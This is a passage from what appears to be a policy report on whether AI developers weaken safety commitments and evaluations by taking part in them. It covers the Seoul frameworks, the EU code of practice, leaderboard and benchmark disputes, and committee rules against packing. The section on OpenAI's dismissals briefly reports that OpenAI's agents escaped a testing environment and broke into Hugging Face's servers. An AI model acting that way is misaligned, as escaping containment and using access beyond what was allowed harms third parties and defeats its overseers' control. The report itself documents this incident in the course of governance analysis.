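This was a stronger promise than anything in the White House pledges, and it had a deadline. But as Tech Monitor reported, the signers had not agreed on a common definition of the threshold, though they promised to take advice from governments and other outsiders. One company could treat a model as too dangerous if it gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, while another might do so only if the model could guide the novice through every step. The second company could then release a model that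 the first would consider too dangerous, and both would be keeping their promise.

The early frameworks had this problem. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collected researchers' criticisms of them shortly before the deadline. Observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and Anthropic had not yet defined its highest thresholds. Outsiders could not easily check the frameworks or compare them.

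This is hard to blame on members who joined in order to weaken the commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul commitments existed, so the other companies at Seoul were agreeing to copy what the leaders already did. Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme would predict a result like this. A draft with a common threshold that companies later had removed would be evidence of dilution, but no such draft is public.

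The deadline was easy to meet because a company only had to publish something. xAI, for example, published a framework in time for the summit but marked it as a draft.

#### Promises that companies can revise

Each Seoul signer writes its own framework, so it can loosen the terms without asking the others. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge the change and assess that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

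The revision reduces what OpenAI requires of itself in some circumstances, but it doesn't change the Seoul text or bind any other company. A reasonable argument for it is that a company that holds back alone may lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. But each company that adopts such a clause makes its restraint depend on its least careful competitor, so a single reckless release could loosen several frameworks at once.

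At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. If that is right, the commitment itself had not been weakened, but the companies were slow to keep it.

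### The European code from draft to draft

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best place to look for dilution, because its successive drafts are public. It also has more legal weight than the other commitments, because a company can follow the voluntary code to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

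The code may keep this role for a long time. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the code before requesting formal standards for these models, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that the wide discretion the Act gives providers could dilute the limits on AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision.

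The Commission appointed thirteen experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 400 organisations took part. The main account of how the text changed is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German campaign group LobbyControl, published before the chairs had finished the final version. It describes three changes that favoured the companies.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Third draft, March 2025 |
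|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk, which companies must assess and reduce | A risk "for potential consideration" |
| Datasets from third parties | Copyright "due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Copyright infringement | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

All three changes weakened the text. Under the third draft, a company would have to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The company would largely judge whether those conditions held.

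There is also direct evidence that companies wanted the change on discrimination. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical words, for moving discrimination to the optional list. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that the two competitors coordinated their positions, though both may have copied the paragraph from a trade association. Either way, they got the weaker provision they had asked for.

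It is less clear that the companies got this change by taking part in the drafting. The identical wording appears in lobby papers they sent to EU governments, which a company can do without taking part. The chairs may also have had their own reasons for the change. Whether a model discriminates often depends on what a bank or an employer does with it, so a provider could sincerely argue that the bank should do the testing. Civil society groups objected that large technology companies had long wanted to move the responsibility to such users. Internal messages might show whether Google and Microsoft thought the tests were pointless or just expensive, but none have come to light.

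Some qualifiers predate the lobbying that Corporate Europe Observatory describes. According to Pistillo, the second draft already asked companies to define their risk levels on a common scale only "where possible", and to give best-effort estimates of when a model might reach those levels. Vague wording in a final text is therefore poor evidence of who added it.

The final code, which the Commission published in July 2025, partly reversed the trend. Discrimination stayed off the list of risks that every signer must treat as systemic, and the code dropped the separate measure on third-party datasets. But its terms on infringing output became firmer again. Signers commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards and to banning infringing uses in their terms of service.

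Most of this argument was about copyright and discrimination. Someone at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted outside evaluation and measures to reduce risk, but this was "nothing compared to" the resistance on copyright. The code is therefore weaker evidence of how companies treat rules on catastrophic risks, which may cost them less than paying for training data.

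#### Did companies have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claim that companies have weakened frontier AI commitments by taking part in them. Model providers attended dedicated workshops with the working group chairs, and 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources said these organisations never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute or write comments, so they reacted to others' remarks with emojis.

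Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said officials at the workshop told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Providers were indeed less than a tenth of the participants, but headcount matters little if one group can talk to the drafters. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain defended the process more convincingly. He thought the arrangement could count as a compromise because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. The Commission had not answered the investigators' questions when they published.

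Officials also had a practical reason to meet providers separately, because only providers know what their models and staff can do. That would justify holding the workshops, but not failing to circulate the minutes.

The investigators were also concerned that Wavestone, the lead firm among the consultants who helped to run the process, had won a Microsoft partner award. Sources said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. Comparing the summaries with the original comments would show whether the consultants had favoured anyone.

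The code was softer and also late. It was due at the beginning of May 2025 but arrived in July, weeks before the duties took effect. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reported that the US government had meanwhile written to the Commission to oppose it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which was looking for corporate influence, complained about delays but did not trace them to any company.

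#### Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

The companies could also threaten to withhold their signatures. Meta's top lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. One civil society representative thought the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, even though revisions had brought the text closer to its position, and argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. As with the banks that left the climate alliance, concessions failed to keep a reluctant member, and they remained in the text for everyone else.

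Meta clearly wanted a less demanding code, and in a confidential lobby paper it called the second draft "regulatory overreach". But it said much the same in public, and its refusal to sign was consistent with that. An inside spoiler of the kind Stedman described would have signed and then failed to comply. Meta may well have believed its own legal argument. It still has to obey the Act, and by not signing it gave up the easiest way to show that it does.

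xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. This was possible because the final code had three separate chapters. For the other signers, xAI's choice did less harm than a successful campaign to weaken the copyright chapter would have done, since their own commitments stayed the same. Anyone can also see which promises xAI declined to make, whereas a phrase such as "reasonable efforts" hides the same reluctance.

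Partial signing would become a problem if many companies did it. Suppose ten companies each sign only the chapters that demand little of them. The code could then have ten signatories even if only two had signed its most demanding chapter. In Europe the AI Act limits the damage, because a company that skips a chapter has to show in some other way that it meets the corresponding duties. In most countries no such law backs the Seoul commitments, so a company that signed only half of them would not have to show that it met the rest.

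### The Paris Call of November 2026

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and one safety group complained that it was too weak.

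It is too early to measure compliance, and there will be little to measure later. A company that refuses an outside test can say that the test was not appropriate. It is easier to check whether companies share alerts, at least after an incident becomes public, because other signers will know whether they received a warning.

The Paris Call asks for less on its main subject than the Seoul commitments did two and a half years earlier. Seoul signers at least had to set a threshold and publish it by a certain date. The Paris Call does not cancel the Seoul promises of companies that signed both, but it gives them a less demanding commitment to cite.

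Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. If the organisers chose mild wording to attract them, it did not work. The companies that did sign may have asked for the phrase "where appropriate", or a government may have wanted it to protect its own companies. Publishing the earlier drafts, as the EU did with its code, would at least show when the phrase was added.

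## Can AI developers weaken an evaluation consortium by belonging to it?

Signers of the Paris Call promised to allow some outside testing. A developer that belongs to an evaluation consortium may also have a say in the test, which gives it several ways to make the test easier. But there is no proven case of an AI developer joining or staying in such a consortium to weaken it. The best documented disputes about influence over AI tests concern a chatbot leaderboard and a mathematics benchmark, which are not consortia and do not measure safety.

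### What a tested company can influence

A tested company could influence an evaluation in at least six ways, and might have an honest reason each time.

| What the company influences | How the test could become weaker | An honest reason for the same request |
|---|---|---|
| Risks measured | The group tests for offensive answers but not for help with weapons | Weapons tests need secure facilities and rare expertise |
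| Pass mark | A model can fail more often and still pass | A stricter mark might fail every useful model |
| Access | Evaluators see only the finished product | A stolen copy of the model can't be recalled |
| Time | Evaluators make too few attempts to find rare failures | The tests hold up a release |
| Publication | The company removes or delays bad results | Some details would help attackers |
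| Funding | The evaluator avoids upsetting its sponsor | Somebody has to pay for the work |

A company can weaken an evaluation by shortening the testing period, even if the test itself stays the same. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. An evaluator with time for only one attempt has a 5% chance of seeing the model succeed. With time for 20 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

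*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from control of the resources the test needs, such as computing power, data, money and access to the models. In the twelve African evaluation projects studied, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources had at most partial independence. The paper also describes a similar division of work among government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no record shows that it ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing.

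None of these cases involved a company trying to weaken a test, but the same distinction would apply to a company that did. A developer that lost every argument about a test's design could still withhold its unreleased model, and governments have often had little power to require access. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the first institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, had no regulatory powers. Some critics also worried that the institutes' close relationship with industry might affect their impartiality.

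### The consortium around the US AI Safety Institute

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. It brought together more than 280 organisations. In October 2026 NIST listed about 190 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also belong.

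A large company can be represented several times. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub are both members, as are the Frontier Model Forum and several technology trade associations. As on Europe's JTC 21, a position that seems to have wide support could come from a few companies. The risk is probably smaller here, because NIST runs the consortium and doesn't need its members' votes to publish.

The government made the largest known change to the consortium. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and said the group would concentrate on AI measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. The National (2026) noted that the new name dropped the word "safety", and FedScoop described the new scope as part of a trend away from safety. Almost a year earlier, NIST had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as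 MeriTalk reported.

The consortium still does some safety work. NIST restarted its task group on chemical and biological security, and the five other groups cover subjects such as evaluation methods, risk assessment and documentation. None of the six groups is devoted to AI-assisted cyberattacks or to systems that escape human control, although the general evaluation groups could take these up.

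This may have narrowed the consortium's safety work more than any member could have, but it was not spoiler participation. The government founded the group and openly gave its reasons, citing President Trump's AI Action Plan. Companies may have lobbied for that plan, but they would have been applying pressure from outside the consortium. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, so an organisation that wanted a stronger focus on safety had to agree or leave. Some of the fall in membership may come from organisations that never signed, though NIST does not explain the fall.

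Members can influence standards early. One task group works on "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST will submit to private-sector standards bodies. Like the scope of an ISO project, wording added at this stage may be hard to change later.

### The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has tried to influence one of these drafts, a NIST standard on testing and evaluating AI. In September 2025 the Forum asked NIST to add an appendix with separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models, and pointed it to four of the Forum's own reports on how companies assess and reduce risks (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025)).

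This resembles what tobacco companies did when CORESTA, their research organisation, developed test methods for ISO to endorse. If NIST copied the Forum's reports, the companies being tested would have written much of the test. But the Forum made its request publicly and under its own name, and NIST's *Outline* had invited reviewers to suggest documents. The outline already put specific testing methods in an appendix, so the request for another appendix was not obviously an attempt to make the guidance less important.

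One of those reports, Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes how its member firms arrange outside assessments "where appropriate", to confirm safety claims or add independence and expertise. The Paris Call uses the same loose qualifier. Developers created the Forum for themselves, so a cautious report from it is hardly spoiling. The danger is that others treat its account of what companies already do as a statement of what they should do.

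MLCommons, the engineering consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark for chatbots, includes a wider range of people. In 2025 it co-hosted a meeting of 34 organisations on testing AI agents. MLCommons (2025) asked them to imagine launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund, and to say which evaluations they would need to see first. The question is useful for a business, but it also settles much of the scope in advance, because people thinking about refunds are unlikely to propose testing whether an agent would help with biological weapons.

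Consortium members have less influence over a benchmark such as AILuminate if no tested company can see the official prompts beforehand and people with no stake in the scores set the grades. Disclosing who pays for the benchmark would also help outsiders judge the results.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such scores, the chance that model A beats model B is:

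P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, while a lead of 11 points means winning just under 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had privately tested many unnamed versions of their models on Chatbot Arena before a release. Meta tested 27 shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories. A company could choose its best version and never reveal the other scores.

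Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if the company's models have not improved. If the scores of *N* versions follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the expected gain over an average version is:

expected gain = *σ* × *m*(*N*)

Here *m*(*N*) is about 1.54 for 10 versions, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. The dispute over the size of the advantage is mostly about *σ*. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would fit a standard deviation of about 5.

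In a real test, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, since a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. LMArena's better argument is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, so an advantage due to luck fades.

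An advantage due to real differences between versions does not fade, and LMArena considers it good for companies to find their best model. But the model that wins the most votes may not be the best for other purposes. Meta customised its experimental Llama 4 entry to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly available version as a separate entry and said it would change its policies.

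The two sides also disagree about whether every company had the same chance to test several versions of a model. Singh and colleagues say only some companies seemed to know they could. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Even so, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every company may test several versions, which suggests the earlier policy was not clear enough.

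If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena also planned to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule requiring the site to publish every private score permanently.

Private retesting would do more harm in a safety test with a pass mark. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing. If the company can test it three times and publish only one result, the chance that it has a pass to publish rises to 87.5%.

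None of this shows that Meta or Google meant to damage the leaderboard. They wanted high scores, and LMArena let them test privately. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the problems may have grown as the organisers made one concession after another to large companies. Such concessions can weaken an evaluation even if no member intends it.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI created FrontierMath to measure how well AI models solve very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for it, but the public did not learn this until OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25%, while other models had scored less than 2%.

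Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else.

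Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch was partly at fault, since the contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know.

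OpenAI could have used its access to train a model on the answers, but nobody has shown that it did. OpenAI tested o3 without Epoch's involvement, so the original score was not an independent result.

A later result gives some reassurance. For the hardest part of the benchmark, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems used for testing, and Epoch withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of those withheld. It therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI could see. If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, one would expect it to do better on the problems OpenAI could see. However, eight problems are too few to settle the question, and GPT-5 Pro is a later model than o3.

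OpenAI's conduct does not fit spoiler participation well either. It paid for a test harder than most available and allowed Epoch to publish unfavorable results. The secrecy was still a serious problem, because readers of the o3 score did not know the company being tested owned the test.

### Why include developers at all?

An evaluation group without developers would avoid some of these conflicts but would probably produce worse tests. Its members could study released products but could not examine new models before release. Adan and colleagues point to research showing that evaluators can't do many rigorous audits if they see only a model's answers and not its internal workings.

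Leaving developers out can also weaken a test, because they know how to get the best performance from their own models. An older results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, suggests that OpenAI's scores might differ from Epoch's because OpenAI used better supporting software or more computing time. In a test for dangerous abilities, an outsider who gets weaker performance from a model may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

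OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against blind spots and build trust. The company has an obvious interest in appearing open, but its argument is sound. A developer can provide a model and explain how it works without also choosing the pass mark or editing the report.

Developers can also gain influence over evaluators by supporting them financially, and this is hard to prevent. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, yet it uses free access and computing credits from companies whose models it assesses. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have developers pool money for independent assessments, so that no single company could punish an evaluator by ending its contract. But the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund with its founding members' money, so the companies being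 tested might still collectively influence who gets paid.

### Rules that evaluators have proposed

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, released a standard called AEF-1. Speakers at the launch came from METR, RAND, SecureBio and other groups, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the event's announcement. Adan and colleagues summarise its minimum conditions for an independent evaluation:

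- Evaluators can put their own open-ended questions to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings.
- They have enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests.
- They have enough time for a thorough assessment.
- They control the scope, the methods and how they present the results.

These conditions address most of the ways a company could weaken a test from inside. They would not force a company to agree to a test, and Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for its next project may also soften a report without being asked.

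*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes terms for evaluators who work inside a developer. A contract would settle their access in advance, so the company could not restrict it once they found something worrying. The contract would also cover conflicts of interest and legal protection, and evaluators could rotate so they don't grow too close to the company. The company would still need security measures, such as activity logs and supervised access, to protect its secrets, but too much control over evaluators' notes would undermine their independence.

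Technical safeguards can reduce the need to trust the developer. When outsiders test a model through its owner's systems, the owner can normally read the questions and could prepare for them next time. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept its model secret from the testers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cautions that the pilot could not verify everything and still required some trust in Google.

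Developers are also writing recommendations. In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which it hoped would help inform emerging standards. The playbook may contain good technical advice, but OpenAI is one of the companies being tested, so a standards committee should compare the playbook with AEF-1 before adopting its recommendations.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

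Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. METR had earlier investigated how OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

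OpenAI said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (CBS News, 2026). OpenAI did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. METR published its report on the incident in late August. The three researchers feared that the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. If employees elsewhere become less willing to speak openly as a result, evaluators may learn less from them, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

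## Which committee rules limit a spoiler, and what do they cost?

AI evaluators are only now writing rules against outside influence, but standards bodies have worked on the problem for more than a century. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) reports that in 1898 the International Association for Testing Materials wanted its technical committees split almost equally between producers and consumers. A packed vote in 1980 is a good test of what such rules can do.

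The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 a manufacturer wanted the code to allow its plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. An NFPA expert panel agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting. Makers of steel conduit and their allies recruited 230 people to join NFPA and vote no. According to the US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), they spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses, and group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits explained their votes at the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, it would have won by about 390 to 164.

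### Naming employers and clients

Disclosure is the least burdensome rule. TMCnet (2006) reported that the IEEE required members of its 802.20 group to disclose at every meeting anyone who had directly or indirectly requested, paid for or sponsored their participation. The wording had to be broad because some of the disputed voters were consultants, and a rule covering only employers would have missed their clients.

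Disclosure helps a chair notice when one company is behind several speakers, as reportedly happened on JTC 21, but it doesn't take away anyone's vote. At NFPA the steel voters followed hand signals from their leaders, so it was probably obvious whom they represented, but all their votes still counted.

A company can get around the rule by paying through a trade association or a law firm, and nobody is likely to check unless another member complains. The rule also puts some burden on honest members. A consultant may lose a client who wants to keep a new product secret, and an engineer who attends in a personal capacity may not want to involve an employer. These burdens seem small next to the benefit, and a committee can reduce them by asking who the client is but not what the client plans to sell.

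### One vote per organisation

The committee supervising 802.20 went further on 16 July 2007, when it gave each company or other entity a single vote. An oversight committee would decide which entity each member belonged to, using members' declarations and any other information it had. Members of the supervising committee quoted the motion in an email discussion, *Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights* (2008).

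Entity voting is the most direct answer to packing. If all 33 people who named Qualcomm as an affiliation could vote, the change would have cut their votes to one, and recruiting another person would not have added a vote. The group voted unanimously on its draft straight afterwards, but its new chair, Arnie Greenspan, said cooperation had already been improving, according to Microwave Journal, so entity voting may deserve only part of the credit.

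The oversight committee had not settled what an "entity" was. James Gilb pointed out in the email discussion that it had combined various individuals into a single vote without a written definition. Another participant, Carl Stevenson, said a modified form of entity voting had been "foisted on that WG [working group] by dictate from on high". After the IEEE approved the standard in 2008, Gilb proposed giving individuals their votes back.

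A rule of one vote per company would have to count subsidiaries, such as Microsoft's GitHub, as part of their parent, or a company could gain votes by enrolling several of them. The rule would also stop engineers from voting against their employer's position, which they can do, at least in principle, when they vote as individuals. The company would instead settle disagreements internally, where engineers who want a strict safety test may lose to policy staff who don't.

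Entity voting does not stop different companies from voting together either. In June 2016 Graham Smith complained that an alliance of companies called DensiFi dominated the IEEE group writing the Wi-Fi standard 802.11ax. IEEE 802's *The 11ax dominance complaint* (2016) recommended counting everyone affiliated with any DensiFi member as a single vote until the alliance changed how it worked. In November 2016 the supervising committee agreed and formally notified the IEEE's Standards Board that "evidence of dominance exists" (IEEE 802's *Evidence of dominance notification from the 802 LMSC Sponsor*).

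All the companies then left DensiFi, and their employees immediately regained their individual votes, according to IEEE 802 (2017). The next ballot on the draft failed, with 145 votes in favour, 106 against and 25 abstentions. Smith, InterDigital and others appealed, calling the remedies "fundamentally ineffective". But Nikolich (2017), who chaired the supervising committee, passed on an assessment that the group was working well and showed no signs of dominance. The Standards Board concluded that the remedies were effective.

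The failed ballot fits that conclusion, since a bloc in full control could have passed the draft. But it is weak evidence, because a first draft can fail for ordinary technical reasons. Companies that formally leave an alliance can also still agree privately on how to vote.

### Attendance before voting

Committees can also make voting rights depend on attendance. In March 2025, members of the IEEE's Wi-Fi group had to attend 12 meeting slots in the session to get the 75% attendance credit that preserves voting rights, according to IEEE 802.11 (2025). A requirement to attend earlier meetings would have prevented votes by the NFPA recruits and by the companies that joined Sweden's committee on Office Open XML the day before its vote.

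Requiring attendance at two earlier meetings would not have kept out a more patient opponent. The steel companies and their allies paid roughly $435 for each recruit. With two more meetings at the same cost each, the total would have been about $300,000. A jury later found that exclusion from the code had cost the plastic-conduit maker $3.8 million in profits, so the vote might still have been worth buying.

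The rule is hardest on groups with little money for travel. Bruce Kraemer, a former chair of the Wi-Fi group, observed in an IEEE report that large companies may pay for 12 or more people to attend a single meeting. A consumer group might have trouble paying for one person. Online attendance would reduce the consumer group's costs, but it would also make packing meetings cheaper.

Attendance rules do little to prevent deliberate delay, because a member who wants to stall the work has good reason to attend. They help mainly with members who don't participate. If SC 34 had quickly removed the voting rights of members who ignored ballots, fewer of its ballots would have failed for lack of replies.

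### Limits on the share of one interest

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, has two rules on influence. The **balance** rule covers who sits on the committee, and traditionally means that no interest category, such as producers or users, may hold more than a third of the seats for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard. The **dominance** rule concerns authority or influence, gained through "superior leverage, strength, or representation", that shuts out fair consideration of other views. As Baron and colleagues note, ANSI recognises that a balanced committee can still have a dominant member, and an unbalanced one may not.

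The one-third limit doesn't always prevent obstruction. Suppose a committee on AI testing has 12 members, four of them from AI developers. If a standard needs 75% approval, nine members have to vote yes, so the four developers can block it together. If it needs two-thirds, the other eight can outvote them. Limits on seats are therefore better at stopping an interest from forcing a text through than at stopping it from blocking one, unless the limit is lower than the share needed to block.

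Baron and colleagues summarise three doubts about quotas that the US Federal Trade Commission raised in 1983. Bodies with quotas seldom applied them to the working groups that wrote the text, they often put people in the wrong category, and members had many other ways to skew the result. The second problem would be serious in AI, where a company that builds one model and buys another could register as a user. The dispute over JTC 21's membership also depends partly on whether consultants count as business. In its 2019 guidance to national bodies, ISO rejects quotas because technical sectors differ too much, but it still asks those bodies to seek balance.

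Balance also takes effort. An accredited body that lacks balance must try to recruit the missing groups, for example by contacting them directly or advertising in the trade press. It must also confirm each year that it complies with ANSI's requirements, and submitting the form late may put its accreditation at risk, according to ANSI (2026). It does not have to pay participants, however. ANSI (2025) describes a fund that can help consumers take part, and without such help a seat for consumers may stay empty.

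### Reasons, proposed text and appeals

Several bodies, including ISO, disregard negative votes without technical comments. A committee can go further and ask every objector to propose replacement text. The objector then has to state what change would resolve the objection, and if the committee adopts that text and the same member objects for a new reason, everyone can see it.

Requiring written reasons would have made the steel companies' plan harder, since few of their recruits had the documents they needed to follow the meeting. But someone could have given every recruit the same paragraph to submit. The requirement also doesn't limit the number of comments. The Wi-Fi ballot that failed in 2017 attracted about 7,000, which would take over 580 hours to answer at five minutes each. A committee can save time by grouping similar comments, as ISO did with Office Open XML.

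Requiring objectors to propose text could silence some of the most useful ones. An engineer may discover that a dangerous model passes a test but not know how to fix the test. A fairer rule would let the engineer submit the evidence and leave the wording to the committee.

Appeals deal with a different problem, a chair or committee that breaks the rules. They worked for Motorola at 802.20, where two panels agreed that members had not cast an informed vote. They don't help when the rules allow the conduct. NFPA's board accepted that the steel group had circumvented the rules, but it denied the plastic-conduit maker's appeal because nobody had violated them.

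Members can also use appeals to delay a standard, especially if work stops while a panel decides. Short deadlines limit the delay. The appeal against the DensiFi remedies arrived on 5 January 2017, and the IEEE Standards Association's *Decision of the SASB Appeal Officers* (2017) followed 15 days later. But a quick decision puts small organisations at a disadvantage if they need time to find a lawyer or gather evidence.

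### Answering objections without counting heads

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) avoids some of these problems by not voting. It has no formal members or membership fees, so nobody could say who was entitled to a vote. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead, which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains in detail.

A chair begins by asking whether there is anything people can't live with, and why. The group has to answer every objection, and it changes the text if an objection is valid. If the group has properly considered an objection and decided that the problem isn't worth fixing, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector still disagrees. A chair may gauge opinion in the room by asking each side to hum, but only to find out where to start the discussion.

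The number of people on each side matters much less than it would in a vote. Resnick describes a group in which 100 people support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In another example, an objector whose point has already been answered recruits 100 colleagues to repeat it. The chair asks each of them for new information, gets no reply, and can then declare rough consensus with five people in favour and 100 against. Under this procedure, the steel companies' 230 silent recruits would have had almost no effect.

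Rough consensus also lets a chair end repetition, which helps against delay. It helps less against a member who keeps finding new objections, because the group has to consider each one on its merits. Resnick says a substantive point needs an answer even if the person who raised it has disappeared. The IETF is also not especially fast, as Simcoe's study of its drafts showed.

The procedure depends heavily on the chair, who needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a good answer and enough independence to overrule a crowd. Jerry Upton, who chaired 802.20 while consulting for Qualcomm, would have been a poor choice. Resnick admits that such a ruling would be very hard for a chair to make and for an appeals body to review. It would be harder still in AI safety, where people may agree on all the facts about a test but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which no technical answer can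 settle.

Resnick's account is not a binding rule either. The IETF published it for information only, and older IETF guidance let the "dominant view" prevail. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), a comment on an earlier version, objected that the draft offered "fundamental enhancements" to existing practice instead of explaining it. Resnick acknowledges that his view differs from some earlier descriptions.

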